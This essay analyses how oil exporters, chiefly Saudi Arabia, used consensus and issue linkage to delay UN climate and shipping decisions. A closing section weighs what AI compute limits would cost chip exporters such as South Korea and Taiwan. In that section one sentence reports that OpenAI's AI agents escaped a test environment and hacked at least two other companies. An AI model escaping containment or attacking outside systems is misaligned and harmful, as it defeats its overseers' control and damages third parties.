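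The exporters did better the following year, when a committee of the UNFCCC discussed the same IPCC report. A paragraph in the draft decision said that parties should use the report as a basis for urgent action. The exasperated chair asked for a show of hands, and more than 100 countries supported the paragraph, while 11, mostly OPEC members, opposed it. The committee dropped the paragraph, although it would have passed under any majority rule the UN normally uses.

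After that, OPEC members could bargain over each new report. At Marrakech in 2001, the parties agreed on a decision about the IPCC's third assessment only after removing a reference to its implications and adding mentions of scientific uncertainties and the effects of response measures. Negotiators had similar trouble in Bali in 2007 and then put less effort into seeking strong endorsements, which suggests that repeated objections can weaken later decisions even when nobody objects again.

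In 2015 the Paris climate conference asked the IPCC for a special report on warming of 1.5°C. When governments met to approve the report in October 2018, Saudi Arabia opposed any reference to the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia and Egypt alone opposed a passage that compared national climate plans with the 1.5°C limit. After hours of deadlock, Jim Skea, then co-chair of the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, let the two countries record their opposition in the meeting report. The special report's summary calls the plans "nationally stated mitigation ambition" instead of using their official name.

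The Saudi delegation held out for two more hours after more than 180 countries had in effect accepted the final draft, according to E&E News' *U.S. 'love affair' with Saudi Arabia delays climate action*. It gave way once it became clear that the summary would go ahead without Saudi Arabia, with a footnote naming the country. Depledge and colleagues describe Saudi Arabia as unconcerned about its reputation in the talks. The footnote may still have embarrassed the delegation, or the delegates may have seen no point in holding out once they could no longer stop the summary.

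They returned to the subject two months later at COP24, where consensus did give them a veto. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States refused to let the parties "welcome" the report and wanted only to "note" it. Ayman Shasly, Saudi Arabia's former chief climate negotiator, later told the website Carbon Brief that welcoming it would be "giving legitimacy to some scientific report".

Depledge and colleagues counted 390 Saudi interventions in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's accounts of the IPCC's sixth assessment, which governments approved in stages from 2021 to 2023. Of these, 97 were on the physical science, 69 on the impacts of climate change, 145 on cutting emissions, and 79 on the final synthesis. But India, the United States and China also spoke a great deal, and some of the Saudi interventions were probably ordinary requests for clearer wording.

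The changes the delegation obtained are better evidence. It got the other governments to remove every reference to fossil fuel emissions from the physical science summary by arguing that this part of the IPCC should deal with emissions and not their sources. It also got the word "unabated" added to passages on fossil fuel infrastructure, which leaves room for plants that capture their carbon. During work on the synthesis, a Saudi delegate warned that if the text mentioned barriers to removing carbon dioxide from the air, she would want similar wording on solar power. The delegation mostly failed when it questioned how much of the warming people had caused.

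The latest dispute is over when the IPCC should publish its seventh assessment. Dozens of European, African and Pacific countries want it published before the parties review their progress at the 2028 conference. Critics accuse Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and others of pushing for 2029. According to Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia defends stance on climate reports amid COP31 fight* (2026), the Saudi delegation at COP31 denied trying to delay science and said it wanted enough time for scientific review and for meaningful participation, particularly by developing countries.

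This defence has some merit, since a tight timetable is hardest on countries with few climate scientists and small ministries. But the Saudi statement gave no date that would be late enough, and a report published in 2029 would miss the review it was supposed to inform. The IPCC suspended its last meeting without settling the question and scheduled another for December 2026.

### The collapse at COP31

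The cover decision at COP31 failed mainly over whether to mention fossil fuels. Turkey hosted the conference and held the presidency, while Australia led the negotiations. Turkey had modest aims, chiefly a pledge to boost electrification. It then issued a revised draft that did not mention fossil fuels, though the 2021 and 2023 conferences had named them.

Throughout the second week, Saudi Arabia maintained that the text must not mention fossil fuels and should promote carbon capture, according to MarineLink's *Saudi Arabia's Fossil Fuel Stance at Center of COP31 Collapse* (2026), a Reuters report. A delegate from an Asian country said that Saudi officials treated these points as non-negotiable, even existential. The EU had also hardened its position. Its climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, told reporters on the Saturday that there would be a good deal or no deal.

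At earlier conferences, the United States and China had often worked out compromises that others could accept. C2ES, an American climate policy institute, notes that the United States sent no delegation to COP30, for the first time since governments adopted the UNFCCC in 1992. The United States was not actively engaged in Antalya either. Several negotiators thought this strengthened the Saudi position. Grace Fu, Singapore's environment minister, said the limits of the discussion had become less clear without one or two major players to define them.

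The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November. On Saturday, Germany brought together island states and other members of the High Ambition Coalition, a group of vulnerable, African and industrialised countries. In a letter to the presidency, they insisted that any deal mention the transition away from fossil fuels. Reuters reported that around 130 countries backed the letter. That night, delegates saw Saudi, Chinese and Russian officials going in and out of the presidency's offices while other groups struggled to get a meeting. The Turkish presidency denied giving anyone preferential treatment.

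A new text released early on Sunday still left out fossil fuels and kept strong wording in favour of carbon capture. "It seems like we are negotiating with the Saudis," said Maina Talia, Tuvalu's climate minister. Delegates were already leaving for the airport. When the closing plenary began that afternoon, the conference's Turkish president, Murat Kurum, said he could see there was no agreement and would not put forward another text. The summit ended a record 49 hours late, according to AFP's *COP31 Ends In Failure As Nations Clash Over Fossil Fuels* (2026). It was the first since 2009 to end without a political agreement.

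Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network, describe the same night differently. They report that developing countries had seen no new texts since Thursday, and that several of their groups had not met the presidency in that time. The developing countries suspected that the presidency was consulting only rich countries. The EU threatened to walk out unless the text referred to the transition, and its ministers pressured a developing country in a "threatening tone". Negotiators from the Arab Group and several other groups then asked the Australian team to leave out anything that lacked consensus, and suggested that the presidency could issue its own declaration instead. Others accused the EU of hypocrisy because it had turned to African countries for gas.

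The two accounts also differ on the 130 countries. Chatterjee and Kung attribute the figure to the EU and write that the request "fell flat" because groups with more than 100 developing countries among their members did not support it. There are fewer than 200 parties, so the two numbers conflict if they refer to the same demand, but they may not. Reuters describes a demand that the text mention the transition, while Chatterjee and Kung describe a demand for a "roadmap", a voluntary Brazilian initiative from COP30 on how to carry out the transition. A country could easily support the first but not the second. Groups also do not speak for every member. Panama, for example, belongs to the G77 and China but opposed most of the group that night. Neither account lists the countries behind its number.

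Both accounts rely heavily on unnamed negotiators, but they agree on what the final text contained and who found it unacceptable. Inter Press Service's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses as EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026) likewise reports that the EU and others rejected the text because it omitted fossil fuels. So Chatterjee and Kung are right in the narrow sense that the EU and its allies turned down a text that many developing countries would have accepted. But the presidency probably left fossil fuels out because it expected Saudi Arabia and others to reject any text that named them. A president who needs consensus writes drafts to avoid the objections he expects, so a government can shape a decision without objecting in the plenary.

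The collapse was also easier for Saudi Arabia to accept. Saudi Arabia lost the passage on carbon capture but kept fossil fuels out of the record, while the EU and the island states got nothing. Fossil fuels were not solely to blame for the collapse. AFP's *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) also mentions divisions over climate science, and Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, points to disputes over finance, equity and historical responsibility.

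The parties did adopt many narrower decisions in Antalya, including ones on the Adaptation Fund, the global goal on adaptation and a just transition for workers. They failed to agree on several others besides the response measures forum. Under Rule 16, they put off their programme for faster emissions cuts, their guidance on national climate plans, and an item on how the parties take decisions.

### When chairs overruled objectors

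Chairs have occasionally gone ahead over objections. At COP2 in Geneva in 1996, ministers drew up a declaration that endorsed the IPCC's findings and called for legally binding limits on emissions. Saudi Arabia, other OPEC members and Russia objected, so the president did not ask the conference to adopt it. Instead, the parties "took note" of the declaration and attached it to the conference report, along with the objections. It had little legal weight, but it gave the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol a clear direction.

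At COP16 in Cancún in 2010, Bolivia alone opposed a package of decisions that included the creation of the Green Climate Fund, because it considered the emissions cuts far too weak. The chair, Mexican foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto and declared the package adopted, to loud applause.

Russia had more ways to retaliate than Bolivia. At COP18 in Doha in 2012, the Qatari president gavelled through a package on the Kyoto Protocol while Russia was trying to object. The following June, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine refused to accept the agenda of one of the standing committees in Bonn unless it included an item on decision-making. The committee lost almost its entire two-week session. The parties later put decision-making on the agenda of the conference itself, and this is the item they postponed again in Antalya. A chair who overrules a determined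 country may therefore get one decision through but lead that country to block the next meeting.

### Delay by majority vote in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, can decide by vote, but exporters have delayed climate policy there too. In April 2025 its members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would limit emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. The money would go to a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

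The members met again in October 2025 to adopt the framework. The United States pressured governments to oppose it, and Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49. It needed only a simple majority, while formal adoption would have needed two-thirds of the votes.

In September 2026, the framework came through another round of talks largely intact despite a push by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026). By the end of November, several delegations were arguing that the IMO's treaty on air pollution from ships could not cover mandatory payments at all. The IMO then extended its regular committee meeting into the day reserved for the vote, which ruled out adoption that year, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework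 Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

Most members, including the EU, China, Brazil and small island states, supported the framework by then, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). In *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), the World Resources Institute blamed "a handful of countries" for the failure. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the choice not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision could make it harder to agree on guidelines, checks and certificates later (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

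The members approved the outline of a weaker text instead. It replaces two levels of emissions targets with a single level that would split in two at an unspecified date, and it leaves the targets themselves undecided. It would also let companies that miss a target invest in cleaner shipping projects, and possibly earn a return on them, instead of paying into the fund. That option builds on an idea from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq.

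MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reported that talks will resume in April 2027 and that the rules could take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. Tonga objected that the new outline only postponed the main disputes to the next session. The opponents have no veto in the organisation, but they have so far gained a two-year delay, looser terms and a proposal of their own in the text.

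### A seven-eighths majority

Depledge and colleagues want the climate talks to allow votes, and mention an earlier suggestion of a seven-eighths majority. With nearly 200 parties, about 25 countries would have to object to block a decision under that rule. The paragraph that 11 countries defeated in 1996 would have passed, since about 90 percent of those who raised their hands supported it. Chairs would have less reason to write drafts to satisfy two or three governments, because so few could no longer block a text.

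But the rule would not have saved the cover decision at COP31. Even if all 130 countries had voted for a text that named fossil fuels, they would have made up only about two-thirds of the parties. The exporters might also be able to block decisions by themselves. The Arab Group has 22 members, and six OPEC countries are outside it. If all 28 voted together, they would have a few more votes than they needed to block a decision.

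A lower threshold would remove that veto but could hurt the countries that most want to limit warming. If Chatterjee and Kung are right about how many governments would have accepted the final text in Antalya, a simple majority could have adopted it despite objections from Tuvalu and the EU. Small and poor states also use consensus to make larger ones listen. Donor countries would worry about votes on money, although the roughly 40 industrialised parties could still block funding decisions under a seven-eighths rule.

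Dominguez's argument against forcing a vote applies even more strongly to the climate talks. Countries can enforce the IMO's rules in their ports, but under the Paris Agreement each government chooses its own target. If the parties voted to phase out oil over Saudi Arabia's objection, Saudi Arabia could keep producing it. However, consensus doesn't guarantee that governments keep their promises either. The argument is also weaker for decisions that don't need the losing side's cooperation, such as whether to welcome a scientific report or hold a workshop.

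Depledge and colleagues also suggest protecting observers' access to meetings and penalising repeat blockers, much as a football referee shows a yellow card. The footnote threatened in 2018 was close to such a penalty and worked within hours.

The parties would still need a way to introduce voting, since the rules of procedure require consensus. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed to avoid this requirement by amending the treaty, which Article 15 allows by a three-quarters majority as a last resort. The parties have never put the proposal to a vote. Even if the amendment passed, it would take effect only after three-quarters of the parties ratified it, and it would bind only those that did. If Saudi Arabia declined to ratify it, the other parties would have to decide whether Saudi Arabia could still block their decisions.

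## How exporters tied their claim to aid for vulnerable countries

Under the consensus rule, a government can also hold up a decision it has no objection to until another issue advances. This tactic is called linkage, or "parallel progress". OPEC members used it mainly to hold up aid for adaptation. Saudi Arabia and its allies would not let this aid go ahead unless the parties also dealt with the income that oil exporters expected to lose.

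### Two kinds of harm in one article

Exporters based the link on Article 4.8 of the UNFCCC, which, according to Dessai, OPEC countries required in exchange for supporting the treaty. The article covers two kinds of harm, from climate change and from response measures. Zakieldeen (2009) points out in *Adaptation under the UNFCCC* that these harms have different causes and timing, and affect countries with different interests. For example, an island needs a sea wall whether or not Europe taxes petrol. But because the article covers both, exporters could say that the parties were neglecting half of it when they discussed only storms and droughts.

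Barnett and Dessai (2002) explained in *Articles 4.8 and 4.9 of the UNFCCC* how this held up aid. Small island states thought the article should bring them help with adaptation, and OPEC thought it should also cover lost oil revenue. OPEC then argued that the two should progress equally. Because donors did not want to pay for lost oil sales, linking the two meant that neither made much progress.

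Tying compensation to other proposals did not always work. In 1997 OPEC members told the rest of the G77 that the group had proposed the compensation fund and the Clean Development Mechanism as a package. The argument failed, and the Kyoto Protocol included the mechanism without the fund. Industrialised countries had their own reasons to want the mechanism, so it gave OPEC members little leverage to secure the fund.

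### Why a deadlock can suit an exporter

Suppose a donor is willing to spend $3 billion to help a vulnerable state adapt, and values the resulting stability and goodwill at $5 billion. At the same time, an exporter demands $5 billion for itself, which would bring the donor no benefit. If the talks fail, other climate decisions are delayed too, and the exporter earns an extra $1 billion from oil. The table shows each government's gain or loss in billions of dollars.

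| Outcome | Exporter | Vulnerable state | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both issues advance | 5 | 3 | −3 |
| Only adaptation advances | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Neither advances | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The donor blocks the deal on both issues, because it would lose $3 billion. The exporter blocks the deal on adaptation alone, because it earns more from a deadlock. So neither issue advances. That outcome is the worst for the vulnerable state and for the three governments combined, which gain $1 billion instead of $5 billion.

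The exporter's threat to block adaptation aid is believable because the exporter gains from delay even if no donor ever offers it money. Without that gain, a little embarrassment might be enough to make it give way.

A compromise is still possible in this example, because the exporter and the donor would both be better off with a payment of $1.5 billion than with a deadlock. But if delay were worth $3 billion to the exporter, it would refuse any sum the donor was willing to pay. A government that sincerely wants compensation can therefore make the same demand as one that only wants delay. They differ in whether they will accept less, and exporters did sometimes settle for workshops and reporting rules.

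Aid for sea walls does not reduce anyone's use of oil, so an exporter gains from blocking it only if the dispute also slows decisions on emissions. Dessai thought this could happen, because unreasonable demands made in the G77's name set rich and poor countries against each other. If a policy would lower the oil price by $1 a barrel, delaying it by a year is worth about $2.6 billion to a country that exports 7 million barrels a day. Blocking a decision on workshops might not delay any such policy at all, but it takes the exporter little effort.

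### What negotiators told Dessai

Dessai interviewed ten people between June and November 2004, most of them face to face and for about an hour. Six were G77 delegates, including two from OPEC countries. The other four were two delegates from industrialised countries, one person from an intergovernmental organisation and one from a campaign group.

The interviewees described linkage as a constant Saudi tactic. Saudi delegates would tie an issue to something other parties could not accept, then insist on equal progress on both. The interviewees also said that OPEC members influenced the G77 from within. These members chaired working groups and sometimes drafted text without consulting the rest of the G77. They spoke for the group without a mandate, or went beyond what it had agreed. Sometimes the Saudis stayed away from a meeting, which left the group without a position. One delegate from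 an industrialised country said that the Saudi delegation defended the oil industry and not the Saudi people.

An OPEC delegate replied that the exporters had little chance to explain themselves. Another interviewee, whom Dessai also calls an OPEC delegate, believed the G77 thought well of OPEC because OPEC understood the problems of large developing countries and gave aid to the poorest countries.

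This is weak evidence for the opinion of such a large group. At most four of the ten interviewees represented developing countries outside OPEC. Dessai does not say how many of them described each tactic, and delegates with a grievance may have been more willing to talk to a researcher working for WWF. Because the interviews are confidential, nobody else can check them.

The public record supports some of what they said. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–25 June 2004* (2004), Saudi Arabia spoke for the G77 and China on emissions from aviation and shipping, and stressed the responsibilities of industrialised countries. Argentina, supported by the small island states, wanted to gather more information and keep the subject on the agenda. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait then opposed wording that Argentina and the EU wanted in the conclusions. Saudi Arabia was therefore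 speaking for the G77 on a subject that divided its members, although the record does not show that it exceeded its mandate.

### The stalled follow-up to Marrakech

Decision 5/CP.7, adopted at Marrakech in 2001, covered adaptation, the least developed countries, response measures and a series of workshops. The parties failed to decide what to do after the workshops, first at COP9 in December 2003 and again in Bonn in June 2004. Dessai blamed OPEC's stance for both failures.

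The Earth Negotiations Bulletin gives a less clear-cut account of the June talks. A negotiating group chaired by delegates from Mauritania and France met five times to work on text left over from December. Its members disagreed about response measures and diversification, and about whether, how and when to act on the workshop on economic models. They also had problems unrelated to oil. Peru complained that adaptation projects had trouble getting money from the Global Environment Facility because they had to prove global benefits, which is hard for a sea wall that protects one town. The French co-chair, Paul Watkinson, reported significant progress but no decision. The Bulletin confirms that adaptation and response measures were held up in the same text, but it does not single out any country for blocking it.

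The dispute was more open at COP10 in Buenos Aires that December. IPS, a news agency, reported that OPEC members' stance on adaptation funding had caused conflict within the G77. A year earlier, the parties had agreed to give adaptation top priority in the Special Climate Change Fund. When donors pledged $35 million to the fund, Saudi Arabia said no activity should have priority over others, according to *UNFCCC COP-10 Highlights*, a daily bulletin.

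The conference finally adopted a decision that acknowledged gaps in carrying out the Marrakech programme. The decision, the UNFCCC's *Buenos Aires programme of work on adaptation and response measures*, still joined the two subjects in its title. The programme led to three regional workshops on the effects of climate change, a meeting for small island states, and one workshop each on response measures and diversification. The least developed countries failed to get the Global Environment Facility to pay the full cost of their adaptation projects, according to IISD's *Climate talks at COP 10 seal last minute seminar adaptation deal* (2004).

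The parties kept meeting but made few decisions. In December 2008 they held a round table in Poznań on how well they had carried out Article 4.8, but could not agree on further action. Zakieldeen reported in September 2009 that the parties had negotiated a set of adaptation measures for nearly two years without reaching any conclusions. In 2010, nine years after Marrakech, one of the standing committees was still forwarding a draft decision to its next session (UNFCCC 2010).

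Exporters probably caused only part of this delay. The donor in the example above wanted to pay for adaptation, but a real donor may prefer to pay nothing. Such a donor also does best when neither issue advances, and the exporter's objection saves it from refusing. Zakieldeen called the lack of adequate money for adaptation one of the major failings of the climate talks. Depledge and colleagues put more of the blame on Saudi Arabia, and argue that vulnerable countries lost out because donors did not want to send money to oil exporters.

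### Why the G77 put up with it

The other developing countries could act without OPEC. At the first COP, in 1995, India led a "Green Group" that was in effect the G77 minus OPEC. Together with the EU, it supported the decision to start negotiating what became the Kyoto Protocol.

But they seldom did this. *The worst of friends* (Barnett 2008) traced OPEC's influence to the G77's desire to stay united. A small country with three delegates has little influence alone and needs the group's support on many issues besides adaptation. It could reasonably accept a bad position on one issue to keep that support on the others.

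OPEC members also paid for some of the G77's work and did much of it. The G77's chair speaks for the group, and the post passes to a different region every year. Indonesia, Nigeria, Iran, Venezuela and Qatar, all members of OPEC at the time, held it in five of the seven years from 1998 to 2004. Most of Dessai's interviewees thought OPEC members held the post so often partly because they could afford the costs. One suggested that exporters might also have felt isolated without it, and that the largest developing countries had enough influence without it. In June 2004, though, Kenya represented the group in the talks on decision 5/CP.7.

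A delegate from an industrialised country told Dessai that China, India and Brazil let OPEC do as it liked on subjects that did not interest them. They had some reason to, because as long as OPEC loudly opposed emissions targets for developing countries, the larger ones could avoid pressure to accept them without having to argue. Dessai warned that this might change once these countries took on commitments of their own.

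Distrust of donors also kept the group together. When the EU refused at COP9 to pay for diversification in oil-exporting countries, the G77 accused it of backtracking on what governments had agreed at Marrakech. China and Argentina supported the exporters in the plenary. Vulnerable countries had reason to worry too, because a donor that dropped its promise to exporters might later drop its promises on adaptation.

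The exporters' defenders can say that OPEC was protecting interests the whole G77 shared. Rich countries had caused most of the warming and were now choosing how to respond to it, and poorer countries bore costs from both. The treaty put both kinds of cost together, and package deals are normal in UN negotiations. OPEC also defended principles that most of the G77 supported, such as that industrialised countries should cut emissions first. The same delegate who described the indifference of China, India and Brazil thought OPEC was one of the few groups within the G77 with any vision.

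This defence is fairly convincing on emissions targets but much less so on adaptation. A negotiator acting for the whole group could have demanded help for exporters and still accepted money for adaptation when donors offered it. Insisting on equal progress on both put the poorest members' aid at risk for a claim that mostly benefited others. Barnett and Dessai concluded that tacitly supporting OPEC might not be in the G77's best interests.

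### Exporters with more to fear from warming

Linkage did not suit every OPEC member either. Dessai roughly measured each country's vulnerability by dividing its income per head by the warming that climate models predicted for it this century. Nigeria had about $200 per degree of warming, Indonesia $800 and Iran $1,000, compared with $1,800 for Saudi Arabia and $3,700 for Qatar. The measure leaves out sea-level rise, which threatens Indonesia's thousands of islands, so it probably understates the differences.

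In the example above, Nigeria would be both an exporter and a vulnerable state. It could gain $3 billion from adaptation aid but only $1 billion from delay, so it would prefer a deal on adaptation alone to a deadlock, and any threat to block that deal would be a bluff. Nigeria would still do best if both issues advanced, because it could then receive both kinds of aid. It would therefore have a reason to support the joint demand in public, even if it would settle for less.

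The national reports that OPEC members sent to the UNFCCC also suggest different priorities, though only four members had submitted one when Dessai wrote. Nigeria's concentrated on future climate change and adaptation. Indonesia's seemed designed to attract investment through the Clean Development Mechanism, which may explain why Indonesia became the first OPEC member to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, in June 2004. The country was also about to become a net importer of oil, so lower prices would soon help it.

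Iran's report was the only one of the four to mention response measures, and it discussed them in depth. Yet Dessai's interviewees saw Iran as perhaps the most constructive OPEC member and Saudi Arabia as the least. Iran had the world's second-largest gas reserves, most of them undeveloped, and stood to gain customers if climate policy led power companies to replace coal with gas. According to Dessai, Iran regarded aid for diversification as a real opportunity, whereas Saudi Arabia used the subject to create deadlock.

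He argued that Saudi tactics even harmed other exporters, because several of them wanted foreign investment that depended on progress in the talks.

### Loosening the link

Aid for the least developed countries was the first to be separated, at least in part, from the exporters' claim. At Marrakech the parties gave these countries their own fund, an expert group and a programme for identifying their most urgent adaptation needs. This support was in the same decision as response measures, but the parties could discuss it separately. In June 2004 they approved the expert group's new work programme without amendment, one day before they gave up on the rest of the decision. An exporter could have stopped the work programme only by openly objecting to help for the world's poorest countries.

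However, a separate track did not guarantee money. Long discussions about the fund for the least developed countries delayed the end of COP9 and were still unresolved when COP10 ended. Donors could be slow to agree even when oil exporters were not asking for a share. The separate track also left out countries such as Barbados, which is exposed to storms but too rich to count as least developed.

In 2007 the Bali Action Plan, which set the agenda for a new agreement, moved response measures from adaptation to the part on cutting emissions. Exporters did not accept this move straight away. Climate Action Network's *Playing the Convention Against the Plan* (2009) was still urging OPEC members to drop the subject from the adaptation talks. Economic diversification also remained one of nine areas in the Nairobi work programme, which was meant to help countries understand and adapt to climate change.

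Saudi Arabia tried again when the parties wrote guidance for national climate plans under the Paris Agreement. According to Depledge and colleagues, it wanted every plan to cover adaptation as well as emissions, and by adaptation it meant adjusting to lower oil sales. They report that it has also used response measures to delay progress on issues that matter to rich countries. In return it has gained concessions on the budget and a place for response measures in the global stocktake, the review of progress held every five years.

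The link between adaptation and response measures now seems much weaker. COP30 adopted global indicators for measuring progress on adaptation, according to the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions' *Key Negotiations and Related Outcomes from COP30* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung reported that the parties at COP31 in Antalya adopted a decision on the global goal on adaptation but failed to agree on the response measures forum. In 2004, OPEC had resisted letting adaptation advance without response measures in this way. One conference is not enough to show that exporters have stopped linking the two, especially as the adaptation decision may have committed donors to very little.

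Exporters could also present their claim as similar to those made in the talks on loss and damage. These talks concern harm that adaptation cannot prevent, such as the loss of an island's land to the sea, and exporters too want help with losses that they blame on others. Depledge and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Saudi Arabia had tried to bring response measures into these talks, so far without success. They do not describe the attempt, so it is hard to tell how serious it was.

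They also propose citing evidence of obstruction when governments calculate payments for loss and damage. This could make delay more expensive. If the exporter in the example had to pay more than $1 billion for causing a deadlock, it would do better to let adaptation aid go ahead.

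## What limits on AI would cost economies that sell chips and computing

If governments limited AI, chip exporters would lose sales abroad, as oil exporters do under a carbon tax. The size of the loss would depend on what the limit covered. AI companies use chips both to train new models and to run finished ones for customers, so a rule against the largest training runs might barely affect chip orders. A quota on chip factories, however, would cut sales directly.

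### Three kinds of limit

The mildest limit would cap only the largest training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, sets out such rules. Governments would prohibit training runs that used more computing than a set threshold, and would track new chips so that only monitored data centres received them. Companies could keep running existing models. If the threshold were above nearly all of today's training runs, chipmakers would lose few orders.

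With a lower threshold, the same rule would halt the training of more advanced models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that many to train its V3 model. The treaty would also ban large-scale retraining of existing models, along with research into better training methods. But people could keep using existing models, and chip sales between member countries would be approved by default.

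Chip sales would probably still fall, because a company that cannot train a bigger model next year does not need to buy chips for it. The company might instead buy more chips to serve its customers. The faster people found new uses for models that had stopped improving, the more these purchases would make up for the lost orders.

The strictest limits apply to the chips themselves. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several ways to limit chip production, including shutting factories down and inspecting them to check that they make no more than a set number of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track and, in the worst case, at all factories that make new AI chips. It considers the worst case unlikely because these chips come from so few companies that inspectors could follow each one. Scher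 and his co-authors considered decommissioning existing chips and the supply chain behind them, but chose a more permissive treaty that lets people keep using current AI.

A training halt could lead to a chip cap. If factories keep producing chips while training stops, AI companies will have much more computing power when training resumes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of pauses, cites a warning by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that computing left unused under an agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended. In the study's own model, a developer that catches up quickly after a pause spends less time at dangerous stages, so an early pause can reduce risk, but one that starts after about month 13 increases it. Governments that feared such fast progress would have a reason to limit chips as well, even if they had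 promised exporters that sales could continue.

Timing also matters because exporters could lose more from a late limit than from an early one. *The Closing Window* would let companies run existing models freely because it judges them not to be catastrophically dangerous. If companies trained dangerous models before a limit took effect, governments would have to monitor how people used them and might allow only approved models. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would have an international agency limit the computing used to run AI as well as to train it.

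### The milder calls of 2026

The best-known appeals of 2026 asked for much less. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reported 1,324 signatures a few days later. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

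OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also spoke conditionally. A week before the statement, his company had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. He said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made more specific proposals in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposes a general pause, but he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

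Chipmakers would lose little from a 90-day wait if AI companies used their chips for other work in the meantime. The power to block training could cost chipmakers more, but only if governments used it often enough to reduce chip orders. An earlier open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, went further than either proposal by calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed the letter.

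### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea has quickly come to depend on chip exports. It exported $63.0 billion of chips in November 2026, or 51.8 percent of all its exports, according to 박's *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (2026), a Korean news report. The report's growth rates imply that the share was about 28 percent a year earlier. Most of the increase came from memory chips, which AI data centres need in large quantities alongside their processors.

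Exports make up about half of the South Korean economy, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). Chip exports at November's rate would therefore equal roughly a quarter of GDP. That overstates the country's earnings from chips, because the value of an exported chip includes imported machines and materials, and because November was a record month. But South Korea also sells other products that depend on AI, such as storage drives for data centres. All information and communications products made up 61 percent of exports in October, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's ICT exports log triple-digit growth in October* (2026).

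Part of this income comes from high prices. The contract price of a common memory chip rose from $45 in July to $51 in November because manufacturers could not keep up with demand. The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026) reported that the trade ministry warned of volatile chip prices. The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, promised to develop new sources of growth outside semiconductors, much as Saudi ministers promise to develop industries outside oil.

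Estimates of chips' share of Taiwan's exports vary with what people count as a chip. Integrated circuits made up 32 percent of exports in October 2026, according to figures in 何's *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. AmCham Taiwan's *How Long Can Taiwan Ride the AI Wave?* (2026) put semiconductors' share at about 40 percent, and the Taipei Times (2025) put the chip industry's at 60 percent.

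Even the highest of these figures may understate how much Taiwan depends on AI, because the country also exports the servers that hold the chips. Servers belong to a category of information, communication and audio-video products that made up another 49 percent of October's exports, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026). Taiwan's finance ministry attributed the strong exports mainly to investment in AI infrastructure.

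According to the Taipei Times article, the chip industry's output equalled 18 percent of Taiwan's GDP, but this figure includes imported inputs. Excluding those inputs, TSMC, which makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, contributed an estimated 5 or 6 percent. Its contribution has probably grown since. Taiwan's statistics agency now expects the economy to grow by 13.28 percent in 2026, the fastest rate since 1978, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026). The agency already lists wider American controls on AI exports and local restrictions on data centres among the risks to its forecast.

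The share of this business that depends on AI is harder to measure. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, reports that AI and high-performance computing account for more than half of TSMC's revenue from wafers, the silicon discs on which it makes chips. But high-performance computing includes processors for ordinary computers. Haver expected AI processors alone to reach only about 20 percent of sales by 2028, though the 2026 boom may well have made that forecast too low.

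### The Netherlands, Japan and the United States

The main companies in the supply chain for advanced AI chips are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. The last three countries depend much less on chip exports than Taiwan and South Korea do. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, but its 2024 sales of €28.3 billion equalled only about 2.5 percent of Dutch GDP. Japanese companies supply other machines and materials, but Japan also exports cars and many other goods.

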